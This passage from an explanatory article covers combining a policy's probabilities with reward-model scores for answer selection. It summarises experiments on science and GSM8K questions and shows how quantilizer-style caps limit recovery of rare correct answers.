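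p(y)^α · e^(βr(y)).

Here β controls the influence of the reward model and α the influence of the policy. An α above 1 makes the policy's common answers even more common, and as α grows without limit, the method returns the most common answer, as a vote over very many samples would. In the running example, A becomes more likely than B only if its lead in score, multiplied by β, is greater than α × log 1.5, or about 0.41α. The full version adds more models, each with its own weight. A negative weight reverses a scorer's ranking.

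They tried the simple version on multiple-choice science questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. A single sample was right 63.4% of the time, and the most probable answer 66.1%. They chose α and β on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. The combination was generally better than either the policy or the reward model alone. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best β was negative, because its preference for an answer was evidence against that answer. A version that fixed α at 1 and ruled out negative weights, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune, could only set β to 0 in such cases.

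Negative weights worked here because the artificial reward model was wrong equally often on all kinds of questions. A real reward model that is wrong on some topics and right on others would need different weights for those topics.

Their second experiment used four small language models and no reward model. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each GSM8K problem, and all four scored each answer by the probability they assigned to its text. Combining the scores with learned weights usually gave better results than best-of-N with any one model's scores or with the unweighted sum. But when Gemma-3-1B (43.7% accuracy) wrote the answers, its own scores received a weight of about zero. Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model (81.5%), received 33.9, more than twice the weight of the other three together. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers, all the methods came within a few percentage points of one another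 and improved results little. The calibration seems to have worked largely by identifying the best scorer. Wang and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and leave the effect of correlated errors for later work.

### What restraint costs

A limit on how much a score can raise an answer's probability applies to correct answers too. If a rule can make no answer more than M times as likely as it is under the policy, it returns a correct answer with probability at most M × p, where p is the policy's chance of being right. On a question that the policy gets right 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 (M = 10) is wrong at least 90% of the time, even with a perfect scorer. Best-of-1,000 with the same scorer would almost always be right.

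Limiting how hard a score is pushed can also preserve the policy's most common mistake. Suppose the scorer in the running example is sound and ranks A first and B second. The quantilizer setting that worked best with the flawed scorer, q = 0.35, returns A 86% of the time and B 14%, although q = 0.3 would return A every time. At q = 0.5, B's share is 40%. An unfamiliarity penalty favours B for a similar reason, and so does an α above 1.

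If the scorer makes the same mistake as the policy and ranks B above A, limiting how hard the score is pushed cannot put A ahead. Best-of-N, soft best-of-N, quantilizers and InferenceTimePessimism all multiply the policy's probabilities by a factor that never falls as the score rises. B starts with a higher probability and gets at least as large a factor, so it stays ahead at every setting. If A ranks second, a quantilizer can at best discard the five rare wrong answers, which leaves A at 40% and B at 60%.

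The cap therefore limits how rare a correct answer the method can recover. On the competition problem where the correct answer, 601, appeared once in 200 samples, a rule needs a cap of about 200 to return it reliably. With that cap, a scoring flaw that affects one answer in 200 can also determine every result.
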